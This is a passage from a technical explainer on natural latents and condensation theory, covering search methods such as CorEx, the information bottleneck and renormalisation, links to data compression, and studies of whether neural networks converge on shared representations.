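Wentworth and Lorell checked the theorems on a simulated quantity θ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and 24 measurements of it, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.5. The obvious latent is θ itself. The program saw only the distribution of the measurements:

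| Error (bits) | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, from one measurement | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, leaving one measurement out | 0.030 | 0.030 |

So X′ did as well as θ, the quantity that generated the data, which is much better than the theorem guarantees. Since X′ has a redundancy error of 2.13 bits, the theorem implies only that a latent that mediates perfectly must have a redundancy error of at least 2.13/7 = 0.30 bits. The redundancy error of θ is seven times that.

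An error of more than 2 bits also shows that one measurement is too small a part. One measurement reduces the variance of θ to 1/5, eight reduce it to 1/33, twelve to 1/49 and all 24 to 1/97. The redundancy error is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the part's variance and the variance from all 24, which is 2.14 bits for single measurements, 0.78 for groups of eight and 0.49 for groups of twelve. Splitting the measurements into two equal halves always leaves an error of about half a bit, as it did for the coin's bias.

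The construction requires the distribution of each variable given all the rest. For normal distributions, inverting one matrix gives all of these. For the beetles, the full table of probabilities has about a million entries, and each additional feature doubles that number. For a system as large as an image, a researcher would have to use a model trained to fill in missing pixels, and the model's errors would carry over into the latent.

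X′ is also not yet a summary, because the redrawn beetle still has twenty features and the single bit that matters is spread across all of them. Extracting the label takes another step, such as clustering.

### Triples and subsets

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests a test that uses only observed variables. Look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two:

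I(X₁;X₂|X₃) ≈ 0, I(X₁;X₃|X₂) ≈ 0 and I(X₂;X₃|X₁) ≈ 0

These are the conditions for a stochastic natural latent, with X₃ in place of Λ. Any of the three variables can therefore serve as the latent for the other two. The candidates are already in the data, so nobody has to guess a hidden quantity.

The test gives an unclear answer for three single features of a beetle, because any two of them share 0.32 bits and 0.09 of those bits remain when the third is known. If the naturalist divides the twenty features into groups of six, seven and seven, any two groups share more than 0.96 bits, and at most 0.025 of those bits remain when the third group is known. The test then clearly detects that all three groups have something in common.

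Three unrelated variables also pass, because there is nothing to mediate, so a search must also check that the variables share information. A thousand variables form about 166 million triples, and each triple requires a table of joint probabilities. This is feasible when the variables have few values, but the tables become too large to estimate when each variable is a big group. The post doesn't report a search of real data. After a search finds a good triple, someone still has to construct the deterministic latent behind it.

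The test also doesn't specify how to form the groups. Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics who works on the theory, proposes searching for collections of subsets of features that share a natural latent. The subsets may overlap. For example, features 1 and 2 might determine a latent, and so might features 2 and 3, even if no single feature does. A latent is more useful the more subsets determine it and the smaller those subsets are. The search can add each latent it finds to the list of variables and use it to help define others.

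The main obstacle is the number of possibilities. Twenty features can form two non-overlapping groups in about 1.7 billion ways, and there are far more collections of overlapping subsets. Any practical search would need hints about which variables belong together, such as their positions in space.

It isn't clear what the search should look for in everyday objects. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post pointed out that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog. But requiring only that the dog remain recognisable when one atom is missing is far too weak. Wentworth and Lorell would like to say that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog.

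This version has a loophole, because a message can be encoded so that any 2% of the pieces reveal all of it and any smaller set reveals nothing. The message then satisfies the condition even though no small part of the system contains any trace of it. Each piece in such a code must hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the variables might exclude it, but nobody has proved this. The same reader also gives the example of a precisely engineered nanomachine, where the position of one arm may be consistent with several different states of the whole machine. The machine's state is a useful high-level variable, but it may not be redundant across any small parts.

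### Searching with one score

A program can start with some latent and gradually improve it instead of testing groups one by one, but it needs a score to do this. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that a single score can serve for both conditions.

The proof uses total correlation, which extends mutual information to more than two variables:

TC(X) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)

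It is zero when all the variables are independent. The mediation error of a latent is the total correlation that remains once the latent is known, TC(X|Λ). For a latent that is a function of the n observed variables,

Σ H(Λ|Xᵢ) = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ)

TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) + H(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ)

The first line gives the sum of the redundancy errors and the second gives the mediation error. Both lines subtract Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ), so among latents with a given entropy, the one with the largest sum has the smallest errors of both kinds. For the two wires on the chip, the logical value B has an entropy of 1 bit and shares 1 bit of information with each wire, so the redundancy errors sum to 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 and the mediation error is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

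The entropy controls the trade-off between the two kinds of error, as the coarseness of the rounding did for the coin's bias. A researcher can try a range of entropies and look for one that keeps both errors small.

The post recommends this score because it should be easier to optimise than two separate conditions, but doesn't test it on data. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort the 1,024 possible combinations of ten yes-or-no features into two classes, so a program can't try them all. It has to improve its latent in small steps and may get stuck at one that no small change improves.

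### Correlation explanation

Researchers outside the natural-abstraction programme had already built algorithms around a very similar score. Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan introduced total correlation explanation, or CorEx, in 2014. It looks for latents that account for as much of the total correlation as possible, by maximising

TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) = Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) − I(X;Λ)

When Λ is a function of the data, the last term is the entropy of Λ. So CorEx and the search for natural latents have the same optimum for a single latent of fixed entropy. The beetles' twenty features have a total correlation of 9.6 bits, and a beetle's kind accounts for all of it.

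CorEx alternates between updating the latents and updating the assignment of variables to them, much as clustering algorithms do. The computing time for each round grows in proportion to the number of variables, so it can handle thousands. In one of the original tests, it sorted fifty questions from a personality survey into groups that matched the five traits the questions were written to measure. The user chooses how many latents to look for and how many values each can take.

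CorEx doesn't require any single variable to reveal the latent, so it can find the beetles' kind without grouping features. But a high score doesn't guarantee that another observer's latents will determine this one. To get that guarantee, a researcher would have to measure the mediation and redundancy errors of CorEx's latent over suitable groups of features.

By contrast, the method in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) requires the user to supply a set of queries about the system that the summary should help answer. For any proposed summary, it takes the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution consistent with that summary and compares the answers this distribution gives with the true ones. Millidge calls the difference the leakiness of the abstraction, and a learning algorithm can reduce it. This finds a good summary for those queries, but different queries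 may produce a different summary.

### Renormalisation

Physicists have a similar problem when they describe a material on larger and larger scales, a procedure called renormalisation. At each step they replace a block of neighbouring atoms with a few variables and discard the remaining detail. Choosing these variables used to depend on insight into the particular material.

In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel proposed choosing it by mutual information. Their method takes a block V, skips a buffer zone around it, and treats everything beyond as the environment E. It then trains a neural network to find the summary of a fixed size that maximises

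I(f(V);E)

This is close to Wentworth's idea of information at a distance, with the size of the summary set in advance.

One test used the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. For small square blocks, the network learned to output the overall direction of the block, which is the summary physicists had long used. Wentworth and Lorell use the same model to illustrate natural latents. When the magnets influence each other weakly, distant chunks are nearly independent and the natural latent is a constant. When the influence is strong, most magnets line up, and the natural latent is their shared direction, which can be read from any large chunk. At the transition between these regimes, the high-level variable itself changes, as well as its value.

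The renormalisation method assumes a regular grid, so that the same summary works for every block, and it needs many samples of the system. Most of the computation goes into estimating the mutual information between a block and its surroundings, which has to be done indirectly because the probability tables would be too large. The method also checks only that the summary predicts the environment. It might not be possible to work out the summary's value from the environment, in which case the summary isn't a natural latent.

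### Recovering the latents that generated the data

Research on identifiability makes the stronger assumption that a definite set of latents generated the data. It studies when a learning method must recover those latents and how much ambiguity remains. Many different sets of latents can produce the same observations, so recovery can't be guaranteed without further assumptions, and the results depend on which ones are made. For example, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* reviews work that recovers a space of concepts up to a linear transformation by assuming that the concepts are linearly related.

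LeJEPA is a method for training neural networks on unlabelled data. The network receives pairs of related views, such as two nearby video frames, and learns to represent both similarly. It could do this trivially by representing everything the same way, so LeJEPA also pushes the representations as a whole to follow a standard normal distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that in an idealised world the best such representation recovers the true latent variables, up to a rotation or reflection.

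In that world the latents z are independent and follow standard normal distributions, and they change between views according to

z′ = ρz + √(1−ρ²) η

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh normal noise. The network sees only some complicated function of z, such as an image. If it recovers the latents linearly, each number in its representation has a correlation of ρ between the two views. A quadratic distortion has a correlation of only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training for similar representations therefore penalises every nonlinear distortion. The theorem assumes that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are latents.

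Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If the latents are independent, keep the same distribution across views, and change by additive noise, the method is guaranteed to recover them linearly only if they are normally distributed.

LeJEPA recovers more detail than a natural latent requires. With ρ = 0.9, knowing one view leaves much uncertainty about the latents behind the other, so the true latents are not redundant over the two views. But a rotation can mix position and colour in every coordinate, so LeJEPA finds the right space without identifying which direction in it is colour. Natural latents are ambiguous only in how their values are named, and they require no assumption about how the data arose, but many systems have no natural latent.

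In simulations that met the assumptions, LeJEPA recovered up to 1,024 latents almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.999, where 1 means that a linear formula reproduces the latents exactly. Klindt and colleagues also trained it on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. R² reached 0.95 when they sampled the joint angles from the idealised distribution, but never exceeded 0.5 when they used angles from the arm's actual movements towards its goals. Both cases used the same arm and the same rendering, so how well the network recovered the joint angles depended on how the arm had moved.

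## How is this like data compression, and where does it differ?

Searching for information that several variables share is close to what a file compressor does. The island's two kinds of beetle have twenty yes-or-no features, so writing down one beetle's features directly takes 20 bits. A compressor can instead store the beetle's kind, which takes 1 bit, and then record whether each feature is typical of that kind. Since 90% of the features are typical, each of these records takes 0.47 bits on average, and the whole beetle takes about 10.4 bits. The kind is very nearly a natural latent between any two groups of ten features, so the compressor saves space by storing the natural latent once instead of twenty times.

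Data compression aims only to make a file short, and may scramble all the information together to do so. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also favors short descriptions, but it counts only the text someone has to fetch to answer a question. The result is a system of latents, some more general than others, rather than a single summary.

### Code length

A cost of 0.47 bits may seem odd, since a file contains only whole 0s and 1s. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, starts from the surprisal of a symbol, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a model gave it. A symbol with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The ideal length of a message is the sum

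L(X) = Σ −log₂ p(xₜ|x₁,…,xₜ₋₁)

If the model's probabilities are correct, the average of this sum is the entropy of the message, and no code that readers can decode unambiguously has a shorter average length.

Arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of L(X) for a long message. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible first symbol, with widths proportional to the symbols' probabilities, and keeps the piece for the symbol that occurs. It then divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. The width of the last piece equals the probability of the whole message, so a binary fraction inside it needs about L(X) digits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the message. Greene points out that training a language model directly improves how well it can compress text, because training minimises the model's average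 surprisal on text.

A weather diary shows why compressed data can be hard to read. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the diarist can write 0, 10 and 11 for the three kinds of day. This takes an average of 1.5 bits a day, which equals the entropy, and each day has its own piece of the code. But if the three kinds are equally common, the entropy is 1.585 bits and the same code averages 1.667. The diarist can instead number all 243 possible sequences of five days and write the number in 8 bits, or 1.6 bits a day. Then no part of the code represents Tuesday alone, so a reader has to decode all five days to find out whether it rained on Tuesday. Arithmetic coding mixes days together in this way across the whole file.

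Ideal compression removes all the redundancy in the data, so the bits of the compressed file look like independent coin tosses. The two halves of the file then share no information, and the only natural latent between them is a constant.

### The shortest program

Shannon's theory requires a probability distribution before it can assign code lengths. Algorithmic information theory instead measures a particular string by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of π, even though they look random.

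The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. If another code compresses the data better, a programmer can write its decompressor as a program of c bits and append the compressed data. The shortest program is therefore at most about c bits longer than the compressed data.

Counting the decompressor's size also prevents cheating. *Condensation* (Abram Demski, 2025), an introduction to Eisenstat's theory, gives the example of the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed file of Wikipedia text. Contestants know the text in advance, so if the decompressor's size didn't count, they could put the whole text in the decompressor and submit an empty file.

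Demski argues that the shortest program for a set of data could as easily be an incomprehensible mess as the beautiful scientific theory some enthusiasts imagine, because it is chosen only for being short. For instance, it might use the same number for two unrelated purposes if that saved a bit.

### Keeping only what predicts a target

These codes preserve everything, whereas a high-level summary discards most of the detail, as lossy compression does. Conklin's *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (2026) gives the example of a phone photo that takes up about 3 megabytes, and the paper it accompanies describes training language models as lossy compression too. A lossy method needs a rule for what to keep.

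The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, uses a target. The user picks a variable Y that the summary T of the data X should help predict, and the method minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how many bits of storage one bit of prediction is worth. Suppose X is the voltage on the first of the two wires and Y is the voltage on the second. The logical value B costs 1 bit and predicts 1 bit, so it is worth keeping whenever β is greater than 1. But if the user picks the first wire's own wobble as the target, the best summary keeps the wobble and drops B. The answer depends on the target, as it depends on the queries in Wentworth's first definition of abstraction.

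*Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2018) describes a related method, LatentSearch, that treats the two variables alike. It looks for a latent Z that minimises

I(X;Y|Z) + β H(Z)

The first term is the mediation error, and the second favours a simple latent. If X and Y have an exact natural latent, it is the smallest exact mediator, so it is LatentSearch's target when β is small enough. If they don't have one, the method still searches for a small mediator, but it may be impossible to work out that mediator's value from either X or Y alone.

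### Notebooks at an information desk

Each of those methods produces a single latent. To explain why condensation produces many, Demski imagines an information desk where clerks answer questions from a known list using notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total length of the text the clerk fetches. The amount of text stored and the effort of working out the answer don't count.

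Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the mathematics were copied into both notebooks, a visitor who asked about both subjects would have to read it twice. It is better to put it in a third notebook with both tags. This helps only because visitors can ask several questions together.

In the mathematical version, the answers become the given variables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks become latents, with one latent Y_S for every non-empty subset S of the variables. For three variables, the latents are Y₁₂₃, Y₁₂, Y₁₃, Y₂₃, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, though some may be constants, like empty notebooks. The latents whose subscript includes i must together determine Xᵢ exactly.

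To answer a query about a set A of variables, the clerk fetches every Y_S whose subset S overlaps A. The simple score is the sum of their entropies. This overcharges, because the notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that the clerk has also fetched the one on differential equations. The conditioned score therefore counts only what each latent adds to those with all of its tags and more:

score(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T with T ⊋ S)

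where the sum runs over every S that overlaps A. This score can never be lower than H(X_A), the joint entropy of the variables in A. Harwood (2026), in *Condensation*, motivates this bound through compression, since the joint entropy is the least that any code for those variables can cost on average. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if the conditioned score equals H(X_A) for every A. A perfect condensation is the best for every query at once, so it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each question.

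### Three photographs

Suppose a photographer takes three pictures on a day that is equally likely to be sunny or wet. On a sunny day the photographer picks one of four gardens, and on a wet day one of four rooms, and takes the first two pictures there. The third picture shows the street outside, which reveals the weather but not the garden or room. Each picture also shows one of eight people, whom the photographer picks independently each time. Within each choice, all options are equally likely.

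The weather has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know it, the place adds 2 bits, and each person adds 3. The first two pictures therefore have an entropy of 6 bits each, and the third has 4.

Let Y₁₂₃ be the weather, Y₁₂ the place, and Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ the three people. The other two latents, Y₁₃ and Y₂₃, are constants. To describe the first picture, the clerk fetches the weather, the place and the first person. There are eight places, so the place has an entropy of 3 bits on its own, and the simple score is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 bits. But the weather narrows the place to four options, so the conditioned score is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, which is the minimum.

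The table compares this arrangement with two simpler ones, using the conditioned score in bits:

| Pictures requested | Joint entropy | Weather, place and people | One notebook per picture | Everything in one notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
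| All three | 12 | 12 | 16 | 12 |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. The single notebook is as short as any compressed file could be, but it gives anyone who wants only part of the information more than they need.

By Eisenstat's definition, one notebook per question is perfect only if the answers are all independent, because otherwise the notebooks repeat whatever information the answers share. In the discussion of Demski's post, one participant said this arrangement is always "perfect", while another said the best arrangement usually looks different.

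### When a perfect condensation exists

The excess cost of a query is the sum of two errors:

score(A) − H(X_A) = D + H(Y_A|X_A)

Here Y_A is all the latents the clerk fetches. D is the error, in KL divergence, of a Bayes net in which each latent has arrows from all the latents above it, meaning those that have all of its tags plus others. The equation holds because the conditioned score exceeds H(Y_A) by D, and H(Y_A) exceeds H(X_A) by H(Y_A|X_A), since the latents determine the variables in A.

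Neither error can be negative, so a condensation is perfect only if both are zero for every query. This requires that each latent be a function of each given variable it helps to determine, taken alone, and that the Bayes net hold exactly. The photographs meet both conditions, since any picture reveals the weather, either of the first two reveals the place, and the people depend on nothing else.

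Many systems have no perfect condensation, even when nothing is noisy. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the results of two fair coin tosses, and let X₃ record whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so only a constant is a function of both, and a perfect condensation would have to leave every shared notebook empty. The three separate notebooks would then take 3 bits together, but the joint entropy is only 2 bits. If the desk instead tagged the first coin's notebook with questions 1 and 3 and the second coin's with 2 and 3, all three answers would take 2 bits, but so would X₃ alone, which has only 1 bit of entropy.

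### Thirty-six points

Suppose 36 points lie on a plane in four clusters of nine. The clusters form two groups, and the cluster centres within each group are fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. Three ways of modelling these points make the same predictions but have very different scores.

An autoregressive model predicts each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model predicts words. The new information in each point goes into a notebook tagged with that point and all later ones. Fetching the first point therefore requires only as much information as its own entropy, while fetching the last requires the contents of every notebook.

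A single-vector generator, such as a generative adversarial network, draws one list of random numbers and uses a neural network to turn it into all 36 points. Like the single notebook, it scores well only when the visitor wants nearly the whole picture.

A hierarchical model has one latent for the shape, which contributes to all the points. Each group has a latent for its centre, which contributes to eighteen points. Each cluster also has a latent for its centre, which contributes to nine points, and each point has one for its own offset.

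To get rough numbers, leave out the shape and put the points on a grid. Suppose that along each axis the group centres have a standard deviation of 16 squares, the cluster centres 4 squares around their group's centre, and the points 1 square around their cluster's centre. The scores in bits are then roughly:

| Points requested | Joint entropy | Autoregressive | Single vector | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
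| The first | 12 | 12 | 186 | 24 |
| The last | 12 | 186 | 186 | 24 |
| The last point's cluster | 48 | 186 | 186 | 57 |
| All 36 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 204 |

The hierarchical model is never perfect here, but it is the only one that uses reasonably few bits for every query. The number of extra bits it uses equals the uncertainty about the latents that remains once the requested points are known. For a cluster, this is about 9 bits. Of these, 8 concern the group's centre, because a single cluster locates it only to within about four squares in each direction. Condensation therefore works best when one or a few observations are enough to estimate the latents precisely.

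### One natural latent or many

Condensation and natural latents have similar conditions, and each can be built from the other, up to a point. Suppose Λ is a natural latent over X₁, …, Xₙ, with a mediation error of at most ε and redundancy errors H(Λ|Xᵢ) of at most ε. Put Λ in the notebook with all the tags, put each Xᵢ in a notebook of its own, and leave the rest empty. The conditioned score is

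score(A) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ|Λ) ≤ H(Λ,X_A) + ε ≤ H(X_A) + 2ε

where the sum runs over the variables in A. The first inequality holds because the variables are nearly independent given Λ, and the second because any of them nearly determines Λ. Every natural latent therefore gives a condensation with at most twice the error.

The reverse construction usually gives something weaker. For any group of given variables, we can bundle together all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. If the conditioned score is within ε bits of its minimum for every query, the bundle mediates between the variables in the group to within ε bits. It also satisfies weak redundancy, meaning we can work out its value, to within ε bits, from all but one of the variables, whichever one is missing. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem requires strong redundancy, meaning we can work out the latent from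 each variable alone.

The bundle for the three photographs contains the weather and the place. Any two pictures reveal both, but the third alone reveals only the weather, so the bundle is only weakly redundant. Dropping the place makes the latent strongly redundant, but it then no longer mediates between the pictures, because the first two still share 2 bits about the place. The three pictures therefore have no exact natural latent in the strong sense, even though they have a perfect condensation.

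A condensation yields a strong natural latent for a group of variables when any information shared by some of them is shared by all of them. The first two photographs meet this condition, and their natural latent is the weather and the place. The first and third photographs also meet it, and their natural latent is the weather alone. The condensation contains both natural latents and shows that the second is part of the first. Similarly, a condensation of facts about animals could have one latent for mammals and another beneath it for what distinguishes dogs from other mammals.

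A condensation also keeps information that belongs to only one variable, which a natural latent leaves out. For example, it stores the identity of the person in each picture in a separate notebook.

### What two good condensations share

According to Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat's main claim is that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. The theorem behind this claim extends the one for natural latents but gives a weaker guarantee about individual latents.

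Suppose Alice and Bob have perfect condensations of the same given variables. Alice's latent for a set S is a function of each variable in S. Bob's latents for the sets containing i together determine Xᵢ, so for each i in S they also determine Alice's latent. If S contains 1 and 2, Bob's latents for sets containing 1 are independent of those for sets containing 2, given the latents for sets containing both. These shared latents are therefore a mediator, and a mediator determines anything redundant, including Alice's latent. Repeating this argument for every variable in S shows that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's latents for S and every larger set containing S.

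The larger sets are necessary. In the photographs, suppose Alice's Y₁₂ names the place and Bob's gives only its number, from 1 to 4, on the list for that day's weather. Both condensations are perfect. If Bob's latent is 3, Alice's could be the third garden or the third room, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty that Bob's weather latent removes. Two observers must therefore agree on each latent taken together with everything above it, but they can disagree about the latent on its own. A natural latent has nothing above it, so two observers' versions must match exactly.

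When the scores aren't quite perfect, some of the information may end up in neighbouring latents. Eisenstat's general objectivity theorem allows for this by using a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents. It bounds the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent by the errors in both conditions for a perfect condensation.

### Latents that need many observations

Perfect condensation requires each observation, on its own, to reveal every latent that contributes to it, which few real observations do. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a looser property, almost perfect condensation. It requires that there are not too many latents, that the Bayes net nearly holds, and that each latent is nearly determined by any large enough set of the variables it contributes to.

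In Eisenstat's example, each observation is the sum of rolls from two different biased dice, and each die contributes to many observations. You can infer little about either die's bias from one sum, but you can infer it from enough of them. If no two dice contribute to nearly the same observations, two good condensations should have latents that match one to one. Without this separation, each latent in one condensation is still determined by a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat says that such theorems can be proved, but describes them informally and calls many of the choices in the definition "somewhat arbitrary".

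A random walk illustrates this looser kind of agreement. The walk moves up or down at each step according to a coin toss. Alice uses its position at some moment near the middle as a latent, then does the same for a moment in each half, then one in each quarter, and so on. Bob does the same but picks different moments. Both have a valid system of latents, because the walk's past and future are independent given its position at any moment. None of Alice's latents has an exact counterpart among Bob's, but each can be estimated with reasonable confidence from a few of his.

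Visual scenes are harder. Suppose one latent describes the rough position of a tree and another describes a branch. We may need to look at the part of the scene containing the branch to locate the tree, but the theory also requires the two latents to stay separate. This works if the tree is much larger than the branch, but not if there are features of every size in between. Eisenstat suspects that many joint distributions of the colours in a scene have no almost perfect condensation, even under a definition that takes distance into account.

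*Research directions* left open how this looser property relates to the cost of retrieval. The equation for the excess cost gives part of the answer. If that cost is low for every query, the Bayes net must nearly hold and the variables must nearly determine the latents. The converse needs a stronger assumption, because almost perfect condensation allows a latent to be uncertain after only a few observations, and that uncertainty adds to the conditioned score.

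### Programs in place of probabilities

Like compression, condensation has a version that uses programs. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* starts with a main program that can look things up in a list of strings. To score a set of observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still outputs those observations correctly, then add up the lengths of the strings that remain.

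For an image of two red squares on a black background, the list should contain one string for the idea of a red square and one for each square. The main program holds the background colour and the instructions for combining everything. Recovering all the pixels in one square takes the main program and two strings, which is close to the minimum amount of text. Recovering a single red pixel takes the same text, so it scores poorly.

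The method fails for a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Each bit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so a compressor can store a thousand of them in about 881 bits. But a separate string for each bit must be at least 1 bit long, so a thousand of them take at least 1,000 bits, and recording the 70% saves nothing. The condensation either leaves out the 70% or groups neighbouring bits together, as the diarist did with the days of the week. In a possible remedy, which Gillen attributes to Eisenstat, the main program gives each string a probability, and the score counts the string's surprisal instead of its length. A single bit can then add less than 1 bit to the score, but the score is no longer the length of an actual notebook.

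### Objections

Demski's main doubt is about condensation's assumptions that visitors to the information desk ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Demski finds both hard to justify except by the theorems they make possible. Asking for the capitals of France and Germany could count as one longer question. And if the clerk could use an index to decide what to fetch, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate, fully compressed answer for every possible query, with no shared concepts.

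Demski adds that the theory leaves out how much computation is needed. Erik and colleagues found the same gap in measuring concepts by their information alone.

A reader of Demski's post found a smaller flaw in the formal definitions. Adding a constant to the given variables adds no information, but the definitions don't count the new model as equivalent to the original because it has a different number of variables. Another reader was pessimistic about mathematical theories of this kind because their assumptions tend to narrow what the theorems mean in ways that are easy to miss. Misreading is a real risk here because, according to Harwood, several people found Eisenstat's paper hard to read. Harwood's exposition of November 2026 explains the definitions and the scores with examples, and leaves the proofs about perfect condensation for a sequel.

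Eisenstat and Wentworth also disagree about how objective concepts are. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory goes too far in suggesting that there is one correct way to represent the world, and prefers to claim only that observers can come to share concepts. But Demski points out that Eisenstat's theorems give conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, aside from differences in how observers express them.

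To fix the desk example, Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. Penalizing only storage favors one compressed file that nobody can read in part, while penalizing only retrieval favors a separate stored answer for every query. With some balance of the two penalties, the best solution should store shared ideas once and reuse them, but Demski doesn't work out that theory.

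## Do people and neural networks in fact converge on the same concepts?

Experiments have to test both whether real observers share concepts and whether those shared concepts are natural latents, because observers can share a concept that isn't one. Suppose two networks both learn to report whether two fair coins match. Both need the concept of a match, so they converge on it. But it isn't a natural latent over the coins, because it isn't redundant; seeing one coin gives no information about whether the two match. Most of the evidence is only about whether observers converge.

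### People and other animals

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a child can learn a word from a few examples only by starting with a short list of candidate meanings. Since the child usually learns the meaning the parents had in mind, parents and child must have similar lists. Erik and colleagues count such quick learning as evidence that people share abstractions.

It is less clear why the lists are similar. Dogs may form a cluster that any observer would find, or the lists may be similar only because parent and child have the same kind of brain and live in the same culture. Erik and colleagues therefore treat similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general, and think psychology may be more useful for finding concepts that are not universal.

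One critic of the programme offers some possible counterexamples. Some societies don't use the number three, and in 1600 nobody had a correct formal concept of pressure or temperature. The universality hypothesis allows for such gaps, because it requires only that a general enough observer can learn an abstraction when it needs to. But this also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can always explain a missing concept by a lack of need.

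Comparisons between species are a harder test than comparisons between people. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond only to visual stimuli at a particular orientation, but these neurons form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of only some species. Different brains therefore seem to share some basic features of vision but not their layout, and these features are much simpler than the concept of a dog.

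### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Neural networks allow more controlled comparisons. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or other data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

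Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found the ten nearest neighbours of each item according to each model. Their score is the average share of neighbours that two models have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k items that model A places nearest to item i, and n is the number of items. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the agreement was still modest. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters. On average, the two models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

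Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each model considers every pair of items. If A and B are the two tables of similarities, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero, then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher CKA scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width, which is how many numbers a representation contains. If two representations are pure noise with d numbers each, their CKA over n items is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this is about 0.5 for networks of width 1,024 and 0.8 for width 4,096. The other reason is depth. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score, so deeper networks have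 more chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that any remaining agreement was due to chance. They found the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed and rescaled the real score s to

max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

A raw score of 0.6 thus becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances.

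*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust raw CKA. Language models with random weights had higher CKA with one another than trained models did. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models' shared architecture.

### What exactly converges?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had compared measures that differ in two ways. Shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues therefore used a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they linked all the items into a network of the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also tended to increase with capability,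 even after they corrected for chance.

They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the models agree about its length:

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the lengths in the two models, adjusted for overall scale, and τ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ = 1 but 0.00007 when τ = 0.01. As You and colleagues made the test stricter, the scores fell and the advantage of more capable models shrank.

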